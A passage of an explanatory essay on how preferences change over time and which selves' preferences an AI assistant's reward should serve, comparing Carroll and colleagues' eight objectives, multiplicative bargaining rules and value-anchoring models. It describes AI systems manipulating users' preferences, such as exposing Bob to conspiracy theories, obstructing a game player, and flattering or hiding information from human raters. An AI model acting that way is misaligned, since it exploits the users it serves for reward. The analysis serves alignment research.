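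One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues replied by comparing the answers about personality with a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and concluded that people had underestimated how much they would change. A second objection is harder to answer. If a woman is equally likely to become two points more sociable or two points less, her best single guess is that she will stay as she is, even though she is certain to change. This objection is weaker for the concert tickets, because a fan who expects her taste to change in some unknown direction should offer less for her current favourite.

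If people do underestimate how much their preferences will change, Strotz's proposal to trust their decisions about distant years looks weaker. Mr. Smith in 1956 may be impartial between 1960 and 1970 but wrong about what he will care about in either year. This favours views like Pettigrew's, which give some weight to the later selves' own values.

In a more recent study, *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to find realistic rates of preference change for a test of AI assistants. At each survey, participants named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale. They rated the same six again at the next survey. Complete ratings were available for 470 experiences that went ahead. After 17.5 per cent of these, between two and five of the six ratings had moved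 by at least three points.

The ratings moved a lot in two weeks, but it is unclear how much of this was a change of values. People use rating scales inconsistently, and a comparison with people whose plans fell through would help separate this from the effect of the experience. The average move of 3.64 points counts only moves of three points or more, so it was bound to be large. Circumstances can also change what people prefer. Someone who starts a demanding job may now prefer quick dinners because she has less time, even if she likes slow ones as much as ever, and her earlier self would have made the same choice in her place.

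Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for instability in moral judgements, which might change even if nothing in the person's own life had. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as each patient's years on the waiting list, past drinking and number of dependent children. Each session included 60 such cases, six of which came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, the average rate at which people changed their answer to a repeated case ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, and was higher when several considerations favoured each patient.

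Someone who gives two different answers to the same case in one session was probably close to indifferent, or tired, since her values are unlikely to have changed so quickly. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models for the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random slips alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so some people probably did change how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had reflected or were bored.

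Averaging such answers is attractive because, if they vary at random around a person's settled view, the average of ten is a better guide to that view than any one of them. This reason has little to do with fairness between selves. The average would be misleading if she had reconsidered after the fifth answer and changed her mind for good.

### When an experience changes the choice

In most of these studies, the researchers waited for preferences to change, but Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, set out to change them. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, participants said which they would choose next time. The analysis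 covered 944 people.

| Talked to | Chose the AI beforehand | Would choose the AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the gap in the last column, which shows that whom people talked to affected whom they wanted to talk to later. The table also shows that talking to a human changed people's preferences more than talking to the AI did. Talking to a stranger made many people more willing to do so again.

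Much of this looks like learning. People who had wanted to talk to the AI mostly expected a human to judge them, and those who talked to a human found the listener much less judgemental than expected. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive than expected, whichever partner they had wanted. In the terms Pettigrew uses for patients, their beliefs about the two listeners changed, but they may have valued sympathy and discretion exactly as before. If so, the later self is just better informed, and the earlier self has no reason to object to her choice.

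The month-long study is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). The share choosing an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned to discuss personal matters but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics, which suggests that merely getting used to the chatbot was not enough to change preferences.

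These people may also have been learning, since most had not thought of an AI as someone to confide in. But a month of patient, sympathetic replies might change what a person wants from a conversation, so that a friend who interrupts or disagrees becomes harder to bear. That would be a change of values, and the earlier self might have refused the experience if she had foreseen it. It would resemble Aneri's police training, which makes her into someone who is glad of it. We can't tell from the participants' answers which of these happened, and the answers record what people said they would choose, not whom they later confided in.

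### What a reversal leaves open

The numerical example of the snacks shows why a reversal can't establish which self is right. On the spot, the office worker ranks snacks by

pleasure + ½ × health.

A week earlier, she ranked them by

½ × pleasure + ½ × health.

Rescaling changes none of her choices, so we can double the earlier function and write it as pleasure + health. On this reading, the earlier self counts both in full and the later self unfairly halves her health. But we can also leave the earlier function alone and double the later one, which gives 2 × pleasure + health. The later self now seems to count her health in full, and we can say the earlier self gave too little weight to a pleasure she couldn't yet taste. Both descriptions fit every choice she makes. The β of one half measures how much the two selves differ, and calling it a bias in the later self takes the earlier self's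 side.

If she also buys a lock, we learn that her earlier self is sincere, but we still have only the earlier self's view. If she regrets eating the chocolate the next day, her regret is no more neutral than Ahab's thanks, because by then the pleasure is over and the effects on her health are still to come.

We could learn more from an experiment of the kind Ainslie cites, in which people choose for a whole series of occasions at once. Suppose the researchers put the snacks in front of her and asked her to choose the same one for today and for each of the next three weeks. She would choose the fruit, because at that moment four weeks of fruit are worth 125 + 3 × 112.5 = 462.5 to her and four weeks of chocolate are worth 150 + 3 × 100 = 450. If a friend then kept the chocolate from her for the four weeks, the friend would have the consent of the self who was tempted at the start. In the last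 week, with no later weeks to consider, she would want the chocolate again.

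## Objectives for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change

Like a trustee who pays out the 100 units, an AI system that someone relies on for months has to choose an outcome. Developers train such a system to maximise a reward function, a numerical score for what happens at each step. If the person's preferences change, the developers have to specify which preferences determine the score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food.

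So far this is the same problem as Schelling's dessert example, but the assistant can also change what Alice wants. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified. The sailors who held Ahab down could overrule his wish to avoid the hot iron, but they had no way to change that wish.

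### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A single reward function, which never changes, scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

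Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function change. Their person has a "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions influence both the next θ and the next state of the world. θ therefore represents the person's self at a given time. Each self can score every step, including steps that occur when the person has a different θ.

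If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the developers can choose it. Otherwise they need a rule for scoring whole histories. With any such rule, they can turn the problem back into an ordinary decision process by including everything that has happened so far in the current state and assigning the whole score at the end. Changing preferences therefore don't prevent developers from training a system, but this conversion doesn't help them choose the rule.

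Carroll and colleagues argue that making a single reward function depend on the person's current state either leaves the choice open or amounts to letting whichever self is present score each step. The second option is itself a substantive rule for making the choice, and they show how it can go wrong.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without it returns him to his natural state. He scores a step of exposure at −100 in his natural state and at 100 as a conspiracy theorist. In either state, he wants his current preference followed even if his beliefs later change.

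Suppose natural Bob gives 0 to each step in which the system leaves him alone, and the system maximises the sum of the scores each Bob gives while he is present. Exposing him at every step scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps.

| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Expose him, if influenced Bob's score is 100 | Expose him, if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
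| 1 step | **0** | −100 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 0 | −90 |
| 3 steps | 0 | **100** | −80 |
| 11 steps | 0 | **900** | 0 |
| 12 steps | 0 | **1,000** | 10 |

With the original scores, exposure gives a higher total from the third step onward. In the last column, we divide influenced Bob's scores by ten, and exposure gives a higher total only from the twelfth step. A system that plans ten steps ahead would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist under the original scores but not under the rescaled ones.

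The sum depends on the zeros of the two scales as well as their units. If natural Bob scored being left alone at 10, exposure in the last column would never raise the sum, because influenced Bob's 10 per step would only match what natural Bob would have had without it. The sum therefore needs a level comparison too, as it did for Aneri's choice of career.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the sum assumes the selves are comparable, and cite Strotz and Schelling among those who dispute this. They also consider the defence that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad, natural Bob would give it a score far below −100, low enough that the change would not increase the sum over any horizon the system might use. But influenced Bob could raise his own score in reply, and the two selves would keep adjusting their scores forever. Once each self knows how the system will use the scores, they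 work like votes and no longer measure how much anyone cares.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that self θ gives to step t, and steps run from 0 to H − 1. The person starts as θ₀, is θₜ at step t and ends as θ_H. For every objective except the last, the system maximises the expected value of the expression.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Comparison needed between selves |
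|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | units and levels |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | units and levels |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | none |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ pₜ(θ) R(θ, t), where pₜ(θ) is the chance that she would be θ at step t if the system did nothing | units |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the course of her preferences as it would be without the system | units |
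| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the current step alone | none |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, t), where θ* is a self the developers have chosen | none |
| ParetoUD | nothing: every self must like the policy at least as much as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and worse for none | none |

The last column follows from the formulas. If a single self scores everything, the system doesn't have to compare selves. If several selves do the scoring but the system can't affect which ones, it only has to compare units between them. If it can affect which selves do the scoring, it also has to compare levels.

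Some of these objectives resemble current practice. A recommender system that learns from clicks comes close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare answers they have just read, then train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, since people judge the answers after any influence the answers have had on them. Such training can reward the model for flattering its judges or hiding information from them. Developers who first learn what a user wants and then train a system on long simulated conversations may come close to initial reward.

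### Where the objectives match the earlier views

Besides Bob, Carroll and colleagues use several other cases. Derek, adapted from Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it, and his assistant could push him into it. A news reader enjoys clickbait at first, but it makes him lose faith in the recommendations. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. She wants such nudges when she is energised but not when she is tired.

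| Objective | Bob, starting as natural Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana, starting tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | exposes him | leaves him alone | news until the last step | nudges her |
| Final | exposes him | pushes him, then stops at the last step | news | nudges her |
| Initial | leaves him alone | pushes him | clickbait | leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | leaves him alone | pushes him | clickbait | leaves her alone |
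| Constrained | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | news | leaves her alone |
| Myopic | leaves him alone | pushes him | clickbait | leaves her alone |
| ParetoUD | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | news | leaves her alone |

(Privileged reward isn't in the table because its results depend on which self the developers choose.)

Initial reward scores every outcome by the person's initial preferences, which gives the earlier self the authority that Strotz tentatively proposed for decisions about distant years. The system gains nothing by changing those preferences, so natural Bob is protected from manipulation. But if Bob starts as influenced Bob, the system keeps him that way, and if he ever recovers, it influences him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

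Derek's case shows that maximizing initial reward can also turn a person into someone who no longer shares the preferences being served. Derek at first longs to be a poet and gives every step of a poet's life a high score, so the system keeps him writing, even though he gives each step −10 once he is living that life. Initial reward ignores the later Derek's preferences and, unlike Strotz's proposal, isn't limited to distant years.

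If the developers relearn the reward function at every step, the system follows the person's current preferences, like Strotz's naive planner. It pushes Derek towards poetry while he longs for it and stops once he hates it. If stopping brings the longing back, the cycle starts again.

Final reward has an odder result. The system makes Derek a poet but stops encouraging him at the last step, so that the Derek who judges the whole period once again longs to be a poet. Schelling worried that Ahab's thanks came from someone no longer in pain, and final reward gives the system an incentive to produce that kind of judge.

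Privileged reward corresponds to the search for the authentic self, and it is only as good as the developers' choice of θ*. They could choose a self who never exists, such as the person she would be if she knew more and reasoned better, or the O'Donoghue and Rabin self with β set to 1. Choosing a self also doesn't guarantee that she will become or remain that self. If we treat Derek's ambition as his true self, the system again makes him a poet, which destroys the ambition.

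Bob and Diana are the most instructive pair because Carroll and colleagues give their cases the same mathematical structure, yet many people would side with natural Bob, who doesn't want the system's influence, and with energised Diana, who does. If both intuitions are right and the learned scores are the same, no rule based only on the structure and the scores can get both cases right. Someone who thinks desires have real strengths could reply that accurate scores would differ between the two cases. That may be so, but developers have only the scores people report or reveal, and those could easily be the same.

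Natural Bob and influenced Bob may differ partly because their beliefs differ. If Bob wants more conspiracy theories because he now thinks they are true, the system could score each step as he would score it with correct beliefs, an approach Carroll and colleagues mention. The two Bobs might then agree, and nobody would have to weigh one against the other. This doesn't help with Derek, whose only mistaken belief may be about how he will feel.

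### The 100-unit example under each objective

Suppose an AI system holds the woman's 100 units and decides how much to pay out in each period. If it doesn't limit her withdrawals, she spends the money as she would without a lock. As before, her later selves don't care about the past.

| Objective | Division |
|---|---|
| Real-time, natural shifts, constrained | 33.3/33.3/33.3 |
| Initial | 50/25/25 |
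| Initial, learned again in each period | 50/33.3/16.7 |
| Final | 0/0/100 |
| Myopic | 100/0/0 |
| ParetoUD | 45/29/26, among others |

Three objectives coincide in her case because her selves succeed one another whatever the system does, so it can't choose which selves will evaluate it. Real-time reward also agrees with the long-run criterion, since each self evaluates only her own period. But Bob's system could change his preferences, and maximizing real-time reward led it to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. A good rule for dividing money between fixed selves can therefore be a bad one for a system that can create new selves.

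Real-time reward is a sum across selves, but Pettigrew's average includes each self's score for every period. Over H steps of exposure, natural Bob would give a total of −100H and influenced Bob 100H. With equal weights, the average is 0, the same as for leaving Bob alone, so any extra weight for natural Bob would protect him. Real-time reward counts natural Bob's objection only at the first step. But the average depends on the same disputed numbers, and if influenced Bob's scores were all doubled, it would favour exposure too.

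ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable") applies the unanimity criterion. It finds the bargain that the three selves couldn't enforce on their own, because the system can hold the second self to 29 units. But its unanimity is stricter in one respect, because it requires the agreement of every self the person *could* become, including those she never becomes. Suppose the system could offer natural Bob a history course that he would love and that influenced Bob, a conspiracy theorist, would hate. Without the system, Bob would never have become a conspiracy theorist, but influenced Bob's objection still rules out the course.

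Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that everyone welcomes, such as a good tutor's, while guaranteeing that no self does worse than it would without the system. They concede that in many settings it permits only inaction, and suggest that developers then ask whether to build the system at all. ParetoUD is the safest of the eight objectives, but Diana's trainer would be useless if it never spoke to her while she was tired.

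Inaction is also hard to define. If Bob's recommender system stopped recommending, he would still see posts from his friends, some of which might be conspiracy theories. For the news reader, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward depend on the same baseline.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

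Engineers sometimes propose shortening a system's planning horizon to remove its incentive to change people for later reward. This works in Bob's case because exposure yields no net gain within one step. Some kinds of influence also take many steps, and a system that never plans that far can't learn them.

Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon is dangerous under real-time reward. They consider a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible selves, and the system can turn the original self into the other but can't reverse the change. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. No one-off loss to the original self can prevent this, because even a small advantage per step eventually outweighs it. Pettigrew's average had a similar weakness when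 police training made Aneri very easy to please.

But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later harms of its influence. A system that considers only the next click will always offer clickbait to a reader who still trusts it, whereas one that plans further ahead can predict his disillusionment. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon may also let a system discover how to make people addicted, which a myopic system couldn't plan to do.

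A system can also influence someone without persuading her of anything. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who enjoys delivering finished soups. Doing a task makes her like it more. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a player who likes handling onions can score more. Real-time reward therefore gives the robot an incentive to stand where it blocks the plates until she gives up on deliveries and comes to like handling onions. Initial reward gives it an incentive to stand where it blocks the onions, because handling them could lead her to like them.

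### Multiplying instead of adding

Real-time reward is added across periods, which requires a comparison that Schelling doubted anyone could make. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest multiplying instead when the periods aren't comparable, and cite a 2010 paper by the economist David Baqaee that treats choice over time as bargaining. Their paper is a tutorial for engineers whose systems share out resources such as electricity and bus services among many people. They mention multiplying across periods only briefly, but they explain at length how multiplying across people works, and the same reasoning applies to selves.

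The rule chooses the option x that maximises

[U₁(x) − U₁(b)] × [U₂(x) − U₂(b)] × … × [Uₙ(x) − Uₙ(b)],

where b is a baseline, so each bracket measures how much one self gains over it. Doubling one self's utility function doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a constant to a self's utilities makes no difference either, because it cancels within the bracket. The rule therefore needs neither a unit comparison nor a level comparison.

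The product avoids Arrow's impossibility by slightly relaxing the independence condition, so that the ranking of two options may also depend on how people rate one further option, the baseline. Hall and colleagues want a baseline that every party finds worse than any feasible alternative, such as a complete loss of service. The product requires only this one reference point, shared by all the selves, whereas range normalisation requires each self's best and worst options.

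That one point has a large effect in the 100-unit example.

| Baseline | Division with the largest product |
|---|---|
| 1 unit in each period | 18.2/31.2/50.6 |
| 10 units in each period | 20.3/31.8/47.9 |
| What happens without a lock | 42/30/28 |

The first two baselines assume that she is guaranteed that amount in every period, which makes the baseline the worst outcome for all three selves. The last one doesn't meet Hall and colleagues' condition, because some divisions would leave one self worse off than having no lock. But it is the natural choice if we think of the selves as bargaining, since it is what they get without an agreement. The result is attractive because each self does better than she would without a lock. It also gives the first self more than twice as much as the other baselines do. Developers who avoid choosing a unit still have to choose a baseline, and that choice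 can favour one self.

A baseline is at least easier to discuss than a unit. The woman can say whether she thinks the fair starting point is her own unaided spending or bare subsistence, though her first and third selves would probably give different answers.

Maximising the product also means treating a self that the system has created as an equal party. Suppose both Bobs would find losing the service as bad as the worst thing it could do to them. With n steps of exposure out of H, natural Bob's gain over that baseline is proportional to H − n, and influenced Bob's is proportional to n. The product n(H − n) is largest when n is half of H, so maximising it would have the system expose Bob to conspiracy theories half the time, whatever units we use. Range normalisation would at least not favour exposure, because it would score every value of n the same.

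Hall and colleagues also describe a practical risk for any system that plans to make up for a loss later. They simulated a system that planned several hours of electricity use for a group of households, aiming to do the best for the worst-off. Its plan gave one household no grid power in the first hours and compensated it later. Such systems normally carry out only the first step of a plan and then plan again, so each new plan can put off the compensation, and the household could never receive it. An assistant that planned to make up for Alice's week of salads with one good evening out could postpone the evening in the same way.

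### Anchoring people to their past values

An AI system may hold people to their earlier preferences without trying to influence anyone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. It represents a user's values as a point V in a space, the assistant's model of those values as a point M, and the values best suited to current social conditions as a point E, which moves as conditions change.

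At each step the assistant updates its model:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)].

A higher λ means that it learns about changes sooner. Meanwhile, four influences move the user's values. They wander at random, they move towards the values of people she knows, and they also change by

α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)].

The first term represents the assistant's influence, which draws her back towards its somewhat outdated picture of her. The second represents learning from experience, which draws her towards the values that suit her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust a closely aligned assistant more, so it shapes their values more.

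A single user without random changes or neighbours is enough to show the effect. Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. Her values end up following it at a distance of

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With v at 0.01 and w at 0.1, she is 0.1 behind without an assistant. With an assistant, she is 0.3 behind if λ is 0.1 and α is 0.2. The assistant also slows her adjustment to a sudden change in conditions. Her values take 17 steps to cover half the distance to the new E, compared with 7 without it.

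She has little reason to notice. In the model, how much people use their assistants depends on how closely M matches V. In the steady case, the gap between them is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. So a stronger anchor leaves her further behind the times without reducing her trust in the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call such cases "trust traps". They conclude that a fixed alignment strength risks locking in outdated values, and favour assistants that adapt. In the single-user case, an assistant that updated its model completely at every step would cut the lag from 0.3 to 0.12.

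Anchoring lowers welfare here partly because of how the model defines welfare. A user's utility depends on how close her values, and those of the assistant acting for her, are to E. If conditions changed so that cruel people did well, the model would count a user as worse off for remaining kind. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescription and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. The model also assumes that the assistant pulls users towards its picture of them, so it isn't evidence that real assistants do. Other studies find that conversations with AI can shift people's preferences, which is different from holding people to what they used to want.

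Even with those limits, the model shows a problem with favouring the earlier self. Anchoring an assistant to earlier preferences protects a smoker's resolution to quit, but it may also keep a woman of forty-five close to the values she had at twenty-five. An assistant that adapts quickly has the opposite problem, since it would follow Bob into conspiracy theories as readily as the woman into parenthood.

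### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that developers stop asking which preferences to satisfy and instead regulate how their systems influence the preferences people form. They argue that people's preferences have several layers, from passing wants to practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values, and that people construct them partly through the tools they use. Even asking about a preference can alter it, since people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If so, no assistant can avoid influencing its users, and a system presented as only serving existing preferences still shapes them without anyone checking how.

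Kanwal and Tran would judge the path that a person's values take over time. The path should be coherent and rest on good evidence, and the person should endorse it on reflection. An AI system should not manipulate her, and it should leave her more able to act when the future is uncertain. They note that societies already shape preferences deliberately, through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns.

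These conditions can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which none of Carroll and colleagues' formulas can do. Conspiracy theories fail the test of good evidence whatever scores the influenced Bob gives them, while Diana's trainer can pass if it tells her the truth, lets her switch it off, and stops when she asks. The formulas depend only on how each self scores a step. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, their reward functions can't directly express a preference about being changed from one self into another, so a person has no way to say that she would accept a change through argument but not through flattery.

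The drawback is that someone has to apply these conditions, and "endorse on reflection" doesn't specify which self should reflect. Aneri recoils from a police officer's values now but would endorse them once she had them. Requiring the earlier self's endorsement lets that self veto Aneri's development, while accepting the later self's lets the system meet the condition by producing a self who approves. Requiring both is the unanimity rule again, which often permits nothing. The coherence condition may also count against sudden changes that turn out well, such as a religious conversion or falling in love.

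The people applying the conditions may have interests of their own, as Schelling's bystanders did. A company that sells an assistant wants its customers to keep paying for it, and Carroll and colleagues expect such commercial pressures to conflict often with users' welfare. A company allowed to shape its customers' values for their own good would need closer supervision than one allowed only to carry out their requests.

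Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves. A friend can tell that Bob and Diana need different treatment, and can apologise the next day if she was wrong. But she deals with a few people she knows well, while a company may have to write one objective for millions of users it has never met.

The conditions are most useful for choosing between paths when one involves deception or compulsion. Suppose the woman who loves travel asks an assistant at twenty-five to help plan her life. It could send her accounts of distant cities or arrange afternoons with her sister's children. She might become a devoted traveller or a devoted parent, and in either case she could have good reasons, know exactly what the assistant was doing, and be glad of the result afterwards. Both paths would then meet every condition,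 so the assistant would still have to decide which to encourage.
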